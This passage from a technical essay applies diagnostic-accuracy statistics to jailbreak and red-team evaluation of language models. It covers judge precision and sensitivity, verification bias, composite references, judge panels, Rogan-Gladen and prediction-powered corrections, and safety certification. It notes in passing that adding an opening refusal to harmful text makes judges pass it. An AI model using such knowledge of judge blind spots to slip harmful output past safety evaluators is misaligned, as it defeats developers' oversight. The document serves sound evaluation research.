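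The multiplication suits an attack that stops at the first flagged response, because each apparent success then depends on a single verdict. If the attack instead collects ten flagged responses to one request, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is about 91%, even at a precision of 22%. With five responses, it is about 70%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. Independence is doubtful, since a judge that misreads one response to a request may misread the others in the same way, so having a person read them is safer.

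Even with a single response per request, multiplying the share of responses flagged by the judge's precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed. The result equals prevalence times sensitivity, so it matches the true rate of harmful responses only if the judge misses none.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Three people labelled each of 596 responses by majority vote, regardless of any judge's verdict. The published figures imply that 270 were harmful, a true rate of 45.3%. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision and sensitivity Gao reports.

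| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses little. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most precise of the four, it slightly lowers an estimate that was already far too low. Gao recommends the correction but notes that it doesn't fix low sensitivity.

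The comparison favours the HarmBench classifier because its developers assembled these responses to validate it. The other three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better wording might have raised their sensitivity. The results don't show how a leading model would perform as a judge.

### Verification bias in practice

Labelling only the responses a judge has flagged causes verification bias in any estimate of that judge's sensitivity. This bias is easy to see in Wan and colleagues' data because their annotator read all 1,040 responses, flagged or not, and found 48 harmful. The table shows each evaluator's precision and sensitivity, calculated from their counts of misses and false alarms.

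| Evaluator | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes/no, stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% | 81% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no stated criteria | 10 | 12 | 76% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 7 | 24 | 63% | 85% |
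| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% |

If the annotator had read only the responses that each evaluator flagged, the HarmBench classifier would have 27 correct flags out of 33 (82% precision), and Llama Guard 3 would have 45 out of 65 (69%). A developer would probably choose the HarmBench classifier without learning that it misses 21 of the 48 harmful responses, while Llama Guard 3 misses three. The HarmBench classifier ranks second of eight on precision and seventh on sensitivity.

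Calculating sensitivity from the flagged responses alone would be misleading. Every harmful response on record would be one that the evaluator had caught, so all eight evaluators would score 100%. Precision remains valid because it concerns only flagged responses. Similarly, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that in medicine, predictive values, which include precision, remain unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets checked.

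Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26%, and a later review of 112 studies that found the bias in 54%.

The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity was 97% on Gao's responses and 56% on those of Wan and colleagues. Both sets of labels cover unflagged responses, so verification bias can't explain the difference. The responses came from different models and attacks, and the annotators followed different rules.

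The classifier's specificity also changed, from about 84% on Gao's responses to 99.4% on the second set, probably because most of the harmless responses in the second set were plain refusals. At that set's prevalence of 4.6%, a specificity of 84% would imply a precision of only 23%, but the actual precision was 82%. A developer therefore can't assume that sensitivity and specificity from a published validation set will hold for a new red-team exercise.

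### Sampling what the evaluator passed

To estimate sensitivity, people have to read some of the responses that the evaluator passed. They needn't read them all. If they choose a random sample, each response in it can stand for the same number of unread ones. Medical statisticians know this correction by the names of its inventors, Begg and Greenes. When people have read every flagged response,

estimated sensitivity = harmful flagged / (harmful flagged + *w* × harmful found in the sample)

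where *w* is the number of responses passed divided by the number sampled. If people read only a sample of the flagged responses too, those need a weight of their own.

The HarmBench classifier passed 1,007 of Wan and colleagues' responses. If an auditor reads a random 100 of them, each stands for 10.07. The full set contains 21 misses, so the sample should contain about two, which the auditor would scale up to 20. Estimated sensitivity is then 27 / (27 + 20.14), or 57%, very close to the true 56%. But the number found depends on luck:

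| Harmful responses in the sample | Chance | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 100% |
| 1 | 26% | 73% |
| 2 | 29% | 57% |
| 3 | 20% | 47% |
| 4 or more | 15% | 40% or lower |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in medical screening. In their example, doctors scan 500 patients and take biopsies from 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and 40 of the 400 with normal ones. They find cancer in 50 of the 75 and five of the 40. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91%, but correcting for the patients without biopsies reduces it to 57%. If the doctors had found two cancers in the 40 patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. One patient in 500 can change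 the corrected sensitivity by ten points or more.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which about 10% received the definitive test, mostly those with high screening scores. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. They calculate that such a study is about as precise as one that gives every patient the definitive test but has 98% fewer patients. The estimates were close to the truth on average but varied too much from run to run, so the remedy is to find more of the cases the screening test missed.

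An auditor can sample more heavily where misses are likely. All eight evaluators passed 918 of Wan and colleagues' responses. At most three of those can be harmful, because Llama Guard 3 missed only three harmful responses in total. The HarmBench classifier also passed 89 responses that at least one other evaluator flagged, so at least 18 of its 21 misses must be among those 89.

The auditor could read all 89, plus a random 100 of the 918. If the larger group contains three harmful responses, the sample will include none of them about 71% of the time, giving an estimated sensitivity of 60%, and one about 26% of the time, giving an estimate of 50%. These estimates vary far less than those from the simple sample, though they require 189 labels instead of 100. If only one judge is available, the auditor could use its scores to guide the sampling instead, labeling more of the responses just below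 the threshold.

The sampling may depend on anything the auditor has recorded, such as other judges' verdicts, as long as the weights reflect it. The choice of responses within each group has to be random. If reviewers pick out unflagged responses that look suspicious, they'll find more harm than they would in a random sample, and the weights will multiply the excess.

A prostate cancer study shows that a correction for verification bias can rest on very little data. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had taken three screening tests. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a computer reading of his scan had found a lesion. The correction had to treat this unusual man as typical of the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the advice to give the definitive test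 to a random share of people whose screening tests are negative.

### Combining tests by a fixed rule

A composite reference combines several imperfect tests using a rule the developer sets in advance. An any-positive rule labels a case unsafe if at least one test flags it, while an all-positive rule requires every test to flag it. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) showed that adding tests to an any-positive rule raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless none of the tests ever gives a false alarm.

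The running example, in which the proxy's true sensitivity is 75% and its true specificity is 95%, shows what this does to an evaluator's score. If every red team is as accurate as the original one and all errors are independent, the expected results are:

| Reference | Reference's sensitivity, specificity | Proxy's measured sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One red team | 60%, 99% | 70.6%, 88.6% |
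| Two teams, any-positive | 84%, 98.0% | 68.9%, 92.3% |
| Ten teams, any-positive | over 99.9%, 90.4% | 55.6%, 95.0% |
| Two teams, all-positive | 36%, 99.99% | 74.9%, 85.3% |

Ten teams find nearly every vulnerable pair, so the proxy's measured specificity is correct. But they also raise 76 false alarms. The proxy correctly passes most of these, and each pass is scored as an error, so its measured sensitivity is almost 20 points too low. Under the all-positive rule, measured sensitivity is accurate because the few positives are nearly all real, but measured specificity is inaccurate because the rule misses many vulnerable pairs.

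These results also depend on the share of pairs that are vulnerable. If only 2% were, using two teams under the any-positive rule would give an estimated sensitivity of 37% for the proxy. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) warns that, for this reason, estimates based on composites may not be comparable between studies. It also warns that adding tests can make a composite less accurate.

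Red teams have an advantage over most medical tests because people can read an apparent success and discard it if it isn't real. If they do this perfectly, the any-positive rule has no false alarms, however many teams there are. The proxy's measured sensitivity is then 75% with any number of teams, and its measured specificity rises towards 95% as the teams find more. A developer with several red teams should therefore use the any-positive rule and have people check each apparent success.

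This still requires the proxy's errors to be independent of the teams' errors. Shared errors are a greater danger under an all-positive rule, because vulnerabilities that every team finds are likely to be easy ones that the proxy would probably catch too.

### Panels of people and of models

A panel of experts can use judgement instead of applying a formula, as a composite does. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, describe panel diagnosis as a group of experts assessing the results of several tests to reach a final diagnosis for each patient. A red-teaming panel might include a chemist and a programmer, and might see the result of running any code the model wrote. FDA recommends constructing such a reference independently of the new test's results, and ideally before collecting any specimens. The panel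 should therefore settle its criteria in advance and not see the evaluator's verdicts.

Three labellers who are each right 90% of the time will produce a correct majority 97% of the time if their errors are independent. But people can share errors with each other and with the judge. Gao showed two annotators 80 harmful responses that judges had wrongly passed after harmless text, such as an opening refusal, was added. The annotators disagreed on five, and in two of those the opening refusal had misled one of them, as it had the judges.

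Developers also build panels from language models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an apparent jailbreak counts only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rate the response as genuinely harmful. The effect of such a rule depends on where it sets the bar. If each judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and their errors are independent:

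| Judges who must agree | Panel's sensitivity | Panel's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | over 99.9% | 59.0% |
| At least three | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| At least four | 91.9% | 99.95% |
| All five | 59.0% | over 99.9% |

Four out of five is a sensible choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, but the table is optimistic. If all five judges wrongly flag the same 5% of harmless responses, no rule can raise the panel's specificity above 95%. The near-unanimous mistakes in Schwinn and colleagues' audit suggest that judges often share errors. Those judges were older and smaller than this panel's, whose errors may overlap less.

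The panel reads only the responses that a faster scorer has already marked as possible successes, so it can remove the scorer's false alarms but not recover harmful responses the scorer missed. If the scorer catches 80% of harmful responses and the panel confirms 91.9% of those, the procedure catches about 74%. The successes it confirms are trustworthy, but a low count is weaker evidence of safety.

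The study records each judge's verdicts separately, so other researchers can apply a different rule without running the panel again. Separate verdicts also make an uninformative judge easy to spot. One judge on an earlier panel of three confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it received, so its vote added almost no information.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

In discrepancy analysis, experts relabel only the cases where the evaluator and the reference disagree. In the running example, even a perfect recheck moves the proxy's measured sensitivity from 70.6% to 83%, which is further from the true 75%, because the experts never recheck the 20 vulnerable pairs that both tests missed.

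*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that rechecking disagreements always raises measured sensitivity and specificity, and that the results may be closer to the truth or further from it. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate the true values from rechecked disagreements alone, even when the recheck is always correct.

The solution is again to sample the cases on which the tests agree. Suppose experts recheck all the disagreements, all 90 or so pairs that both tests flagged, and a random 100 of the 772 that neither flagged. About 2.6 of the 100 should be vulnerable. Since each sampled pair represents 7.7 pairs, the estimate is that both tests missed 20 vulnerable pairs, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. Chance affects this estimate less than it did with the HarmBench classifier, because the experts have already confirmed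 180 vulnerable pairs. Finding only one vulnerable pair in the sample would give a sensitivity of 80%, and finding five would give 69%.

Hawkins and colleagues work through an invented example with 3,000 specimens. They apply a perfect test to 200 specimens from each of the four cells of the two-by-two table, 800 in all, and the estimate of the new test's sensitivity rises from 90% to 95.6%. Reaching the same precision without the original reference would have taken about 1,450 perfect tests. A red team can therefore save expert time by sorting cases into groups, even when its verdicts are too unreliable to be treated as correct answers.

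Reviewing only the cases where two versions of an evaluator disagree can be enough to compare them. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect which version is more accurate. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* describes a medical comparison of an updated model with its predecessor in which experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The analysis estimated the new model's specificity at 87.5%, compared with 88.9% in a separate validation. Both put sensitivity at 99.1%. The method needs additional inputs to turn a difference between versions into an error rate, and uncertainty in those inputs widened its margins of error.

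All these recheck methods work better for single responses than for model-behaviour pairs. Experts can usually determine a response's status by reading it, but rechecking a pair that neither test flagged requires another search, which can also fail. According to FDA, a recheck that is not itself a reference standard yields little or no usable information about the new test's performance. When no acceptable reference exists and nobody can construct one, FDA advises against using the words "sensitivity" and "specificity". The developer in the running example would instead report that the proxy has 70.6% positive agreement and 88.6% negative agreement with this red team, and publish the full two-by-two table and a description of how the team worked.

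## Correcting for a reference whose error rates are known

A developer who knows how often the red team misses vulnerabilities and raises false alarms can calculate a proxy's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. Similar algebra turns the share of responses a judge flags into an estimate of the true attack success rate (ASR). Both corrections are simple to derive, but their results can be badly wrong if the error rates used are wrong.

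### Recovering the proxy's true accuracy

The red team has sensitivity Se_r and specificity Sp_r. Of *N* model-behaviour pairs, *a* are flagged by both tests, *b* by the proxy only, *c* by the red team only, and *d* by neither.

Suppose the proxy flags *x* truly vulnerable pairs and *y* safe ones, so *a* + *b* = *x* + *y*. If the errors are independent, the red team misses a share 1 − Se_r of the *x* and passes a share Sp_r of the *y*:

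*b* = (1 − Se_r)*x* + Sp_r × *y*

Multiplying *a* + *b* by Sp_r and subtracting *b* gets rid of *y*:

(*a* + *b*)Sp_r − *b* = (Se_r + Sp_r − 1)*x*

The red team's positives, *a* + *c*, consist of Se_r × *V* real finds, where *V* is the number of vulnerable pairs, and (1 − Sp_r)(*N* − *V*) false alarms. Rearranged, this is

*N*(Sp_r − 1) + *a* + *c* = (Se_r + Sp_r − 1)*V*

The proxy's sensitivity is *x*/*V*, so dividing one line by the other gives

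sensitivity = ((*a* + *b*)Sp_r − *b*) / (*N*(Sp_r − 1) + *a* + *c*)

The same steps for the pairs that the proxy passes give

specificity = ((*c* + *d*)Se_r − *c*) / (*N* × Se_r − (*a* + *c*))

Medical statisticians credit this correction to Gart and Buck and to Staquet and colleagues. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two versions are equivalent.

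In the running example of 1,000 pairs, the red team has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, and the four counts are 90.4, 99.6, 37.6 and 772.4. The evaluator's corrected sensitivity is 88.5/118, or 75%, and its corrected specificity is 448.4/472, or 95%. Both equal the true values, whereas the uncorrected figures were 70.6% and 88.6%.

### Wrong error rates in, wrong accuracy out

The formula for the proxy's sensitivity uses only the red team's specificity, and the formula for its specificity uses only the red team's sensitivity. The developer can therefore vary the two assumptions separately:

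| Assumed Sp_r | Proxy's sensitivity | Assumed Se_r | Proxy's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.6% | 100% | 88.6% |
| 99% (true) | 75.0% | 80% | 90.8% |
| 98% | 80.2% | 60% (true) | 95.0% |
| 97% | 86.4% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 103.7% | 40% | 105.3% |

If the figure used for the red team's specificity is off by one point, the estimate of the proxy's sensitivity shifts by about five points. An error of 20 points in the red team's sensitivity shifts the estimate of the proxy's specificity by about the same amount. The larger effect of errors in specificity is another reason to have people read every apparent success.

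Impossible results are of some use because they rule out the assumptions behind them. If the errors are independent, these counts imply that the red team's specificity can't be below *d*/(*c* + *d*), or 95.4%, and its sensitivity can't be below *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 47.6%. Suppose the developer had estimated the red team's sensitivity with positive controls, as Kaur recommends, and the team had succeeded on 12 of 20 controls. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%, so the proxy's specificity could be anywhere from 91% to 100%.

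The correction is least reliable when vulnerable pairs are rare. If only 2% of the pairs were vulnerable, assuming the red team's specificity was 98% instead of 99% would give the proxy an estimated sensitivity of 456%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that the correction can produce impossible values when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. In one of their simulations, at a prevalence of 1%, the average estimated sensitivity was about five trillion. Samples in which the correction's denominator is near zero dominate such an average.

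Their clinical data show how much a correction can depend on error rates taken from another study. Doctors had compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy in patients with HIV, and the test's sensitivity against the biopsy was 65%. According to another study, the biopsy itself had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. Correcting for those errors raised the cell test's sensitivity to 89%, with a confidence interval of 79% to 95%. But that interval was calculated as if the biopsy's error rates were known exactly. If the biopsy's specificity were 93%, the same formula would give a sensitivity of 82% for the cell test, and if it were 89%, almost 100%.

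A developer should also check whether a published formula converts measured accuracy to true accuracy or the reverse. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested a second method, attributed to Brenner, which gave estimates that were consistently too low. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* suggests that they misread Brenner, whose equations convert true accuracy to measured accuracy. The equations that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues printed do convert in that direction. In the running example, this method would lower the proxy's sensitivity from 70.6% to 64.6% instead of raising it to 75%.

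### What independence was doing

In the second version of the running example, where the proxy shares many of the red team's weaknesses, the four counts are 114, 76, 14 and 796. With the red team's correct error rates, the formulas give

sensitivity = (190 × 0.99 − 76) / 118 = 95%

specificity = (810 × 0.60 − 14) / 472 = 100%

The true sensitivity and specificity are still 75% and 95%, so both corrected estimates are wrong, though nothing in the output looks wrong. The uncorrected sensitivity, 89.1%, was already too high, and the correction moves it further from the true value. The uncorrected specificity was 3.7 points too low, and the corrected one is 5 points too high.

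Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found that the correction failed when the two tests' errors were clearly correlated. They recommend other methods, such as latent class models, for that case. A developer therefore needs some reason to think the errors are independent before using the formula.

### Correcting the attack success rate

The second correction estimates how often attacks truly succeed, given a judge's error rates. Since the expected ASR with one response per goal is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), solving for the true rate gives

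corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it corrects an observed harmful-response rate of 22% to 20%, and one of 5.85% to 1%. Unlike multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, it adds back the harmful responses that the judge missed.

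The denominator measures how much the judge's verdict depends on the truth. A judge that flags 30% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones has a denominator of zero, and its flags carry no information about the true rate. When the denominator is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies small errors in the observed rate. The judge above has a denominator of 0.85, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B missed most harmful responses in Gao's comparison of judges and had a denominator of about 0.16, so the same error becomes about six points.

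Even with a good test, a corrected estimate can be unstable if the test's error rates were measured on few cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected women and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the estimate's variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. If none of them had tested positive, instead of one, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

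### Intervals, and where to spend the labels

Rogan and Gladen also gave a formula for the variance:

variance = [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *r*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *o* is the observed rate among *n* judged responses, *r* is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m*₁ responses that people labelled harmful and *m*₀ that they labelled harmless. The first term shrinks as the judge classifies more responses, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only with more human labels.

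Lee, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends an interval based on this formula, with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended.

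They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but the example is favourable. The observed rate is 30% and the judge's specificity is 70%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval is cut off below zero. At an observed rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide for the same number of labels.

If a model is quite safe, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 responses, 1% of them harmful, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses to measure its errors. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the developer can't tell a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Lee and colleagues derive a better split:

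*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*o* − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

This gives about 184 harmless labels and 16 harmful ones, and lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. But having people label 200 randomly chosen responses, and ignoring the judge, would give a standard error of 0.7 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge's corrected rate is a better estimate than one from the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected rate can be better, and at 90% it is better only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, specificity must be at least about 99.3%. None of the seven judge models they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

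### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the judge's labels with human labels without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It adjusts the judge's rate over all responses by the average difference between human and judge labels on a random sample. For example, if a judge flags 22% of 10,000 responses, and in a random sample of 500 it flags 115 (23%) while people label 104 (20.8%) harmful, the difference is 2.2 percentage points. The estimate is then 22% − 2.2%, or 19.8%.

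A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. PPI++ picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, so in large samples it does at least as well as either. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the labelled responses are a random sample, PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes/no labels.

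The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge above with 10,000 judged responses and 200 human labels.

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 labels of each kind | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Human labels alone | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| PPI | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The judge cuts the standard error almost in half when 40% of responses are truly harmful, but hardly reduces it when 1% are, because its false alarms are then five times as common as harmful responses.

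Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating people's choices as the truth. Human labels covered a random 10% of the data, or 41 to 49 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. The human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so these rather weak judges seem to have added nothing.

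PPI needs a random sample of the responses under test. Suppose a developer instead uses an older validation set in which half the responses are harmful. The judge flags 47.5% of that set, 2.5 points too few, so PPI adds 2.5 points to every new result. If a model's true rate is 1%, the judge flags 5.85% of its responses, and PPI raises that estimate to 8.35%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 1%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. A developer who can label a random sample from each new exercise should use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen suits a fixed validation set, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses.

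### Certifying that a model is safe enough

A regulator may want to know only whether the rate of harmful responses is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses an imperfect judge. The test first converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag responses from a model exactly at that limit. For a limit of 5% and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, that rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so that an unsafe model passes no more than about 5% of the time.

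Suppose the judge reads 10,000 responses, and its error rates are estimated from 100 harmful and 400 harmless responses that people have labelled. To pass, a model must then have fewer than about 7.5% of its responses flagged, down from 9.25%. That threshold corresponds to a true rate of 2.9%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 8.8%, or a true rate of 4.4%. A model with a true rate of 3.5% is within the limit, but it would usually fail when the error rates are estimated and pass when they are known. Feng, Shen and colleagues call this loss from estimating the judge's errors the "Oracle Gap".

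| Test for a limit of 5% | True rate at which about half of models pass |
|---|---|
| Judge with 95% specificity, error rates known | 4.4% |
| Judge with 95% specificity, error rates estimated | 2.9% |
| Judge with 99% specificity, error rates estimated | 4.0% |
| 500 random human labels, no judge | 3.4% |

The judge with 95% specificity is worse than no judge, while the one with 99% is better. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive the exact condition for a judge to help, which is very close to Lee and colleagues' rule. They also ran their test on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's answers to harmful requests. Tests based on PPI usually approved more of the safe models than theirs did, but none approved as many as a test with known error rates. They defend their method on the grounds that it shows how good the judge is, which helps a developer choose one. The developer needs separate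 data for that choice, since picking the judge that looks best on the calibration labels makes an unsafe model more likely to pass.

Feng, Shen and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor with very few labelled harmful responses. This limitation matters for safe models, which produce few harmful responses to label.

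### When error rates don't carry over

All these corrections except PPI assume that the judge errs at the same rates on the new responses as on the labelled ones. If the rates differ, the corrected ASR can even be negative. For example, the HarmBench classifier flagged 3.2% of Wan and colleagues' responses, and correcting that figure with the classifier's error rates on Gao's responses gives an ASR of −16%.

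A negative rate reveals the problem, but a wrong correction can also produce plausible rates. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the observed ASRs were 46% and 60% for two models with the same true rate of 50%. If a developer corrects both with the judge's average error rates, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 77%, the results are 38% and 62%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Correcting each model's ASR with the judge's error rates on that model would give 50% for both.

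Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases of such differences. One research team noticed that two of its judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. A judge's accuracy can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, which may make the target model produce confused answers that judges wrongly flag. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack.

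Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the exact error that a borrowed correction leaves, however many responses the judge reads:

error = [*r*(Se − Se₀) + (1 − *r*)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)

Se₀ and Sp₀ are the borrowed error rates, Se and Sp are the judge's real ones for this model, and *r* is the model's true rate. In the example above, the error is −12 points for the first model and +12 for the second. The corrected rates rank two models in the wrong order when the difference between their errors is larger than the difference between their true rates and has the opposite sign. If the second model's true rate were 40%, it would be ten points safer than the first, but its corrected rate would be 52%, compared with 38% for the first.

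Ameur and colleagues study judges that decide whether an agent succeeded at its task. Even if a judge isn't told which agent it is grading, it may treat agents differently, because one tends to take longer routes or fail in ways that are harder to spot. They cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges had sensitivities of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. They didn't rerun that analysis, which doesn't show that length caused the drop.

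In their own simulation with four agents, correcting every agent with the same error rates left errors of up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. They designed the simulation around errors that vary with the route an agent takes, so it shows how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority isn't a dependable remedy, because on the kinds of runs where the judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than a single answer.

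A developer could measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of run, but that takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the target agent's runs were of a kind with enough labels, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 8 points. Having people label a random 12% of the target agent's own runs reduced it to about 2 points. Their method, a relative of PPI, predicts every run's label and then adds the prediction errors found in the labelled runs, weighting each error by the inverse of the run's chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided that people label correctly and runs are selected at random with known chances.

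Developers who check the results after every new label, and stop when the interval looks decisive, need a wider interval. In 200 simulated audits of 3,000 runs each, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of audits. Confidence sequences, which are intervals that allow for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%.

### Publishing a range of ranks

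Without labels for some kinds of response, the data may support only a range for each model's rate. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, the kinds of run with enough labels contribute 44.5 percentage points to an agent's success rate, and the other kinds make up 20% of its runs. The agent could have failed all of those runs or succeeded on all of them, so its rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on the unlabelled runs as on short ones gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

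Ranges like this can go directly into a ranking. For *K* models, where rank 1 is the safest, a model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are certainly safer, and its worst is *K* minus the number that are certainly less safe. One model is certainly safer than another if its whole range lies below the other's. With four invented models:

| Model | Range for the true ASR | Possible ranks |
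|---|---|---|
| A | 2% to 6% | 1 to 2 |
| B | 5% to 11% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 9% to 15% | 2 to 3 |
| D | 20% to 28% | 4 |

A developer could say that D is the least safe and that A is safer than C, but not whether A is safer than B. In 1,000 simulations in which the centres of the ranges were slightly off, the sets of possible ranks always contained every model's true rank. Ranking the models by the midpoints of their ranges never gave the correct order.

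The ranges have to hold for all the models at once, so each needs a stricter confidence level than it would alone. They also have to account for related test cases. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When the analysis treated the tasks as independent, 19% of runs produced a false claim that one system was better than another. Grouping the tasks by project reduced this to 3.5%. Red-team prompts written from the same template also need to be grouped in the analysis.

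## Estimating accuracy with no trusted reference: latent class analysis

The corrections for an imperfect reference work only if the developer knows one test's error rates or has correct human labels. For model-behaviour pairs, the developer often has neither, because a second search can miss vulnerabilities too. Latent class analysis estimates every test's error rates and the share of pairs that are vulnerable, using only the tests' results on the same pairs. But it requires assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. The simplest version assumes that the errors are conditionally independent.

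### What agreement reveals

We now add a third test to the running example of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them vulnerable. This test is an automated attack suite that tries many kinds of attack on each pair, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The red team flags 128 pairs, the suite 250 and the proxy 190.

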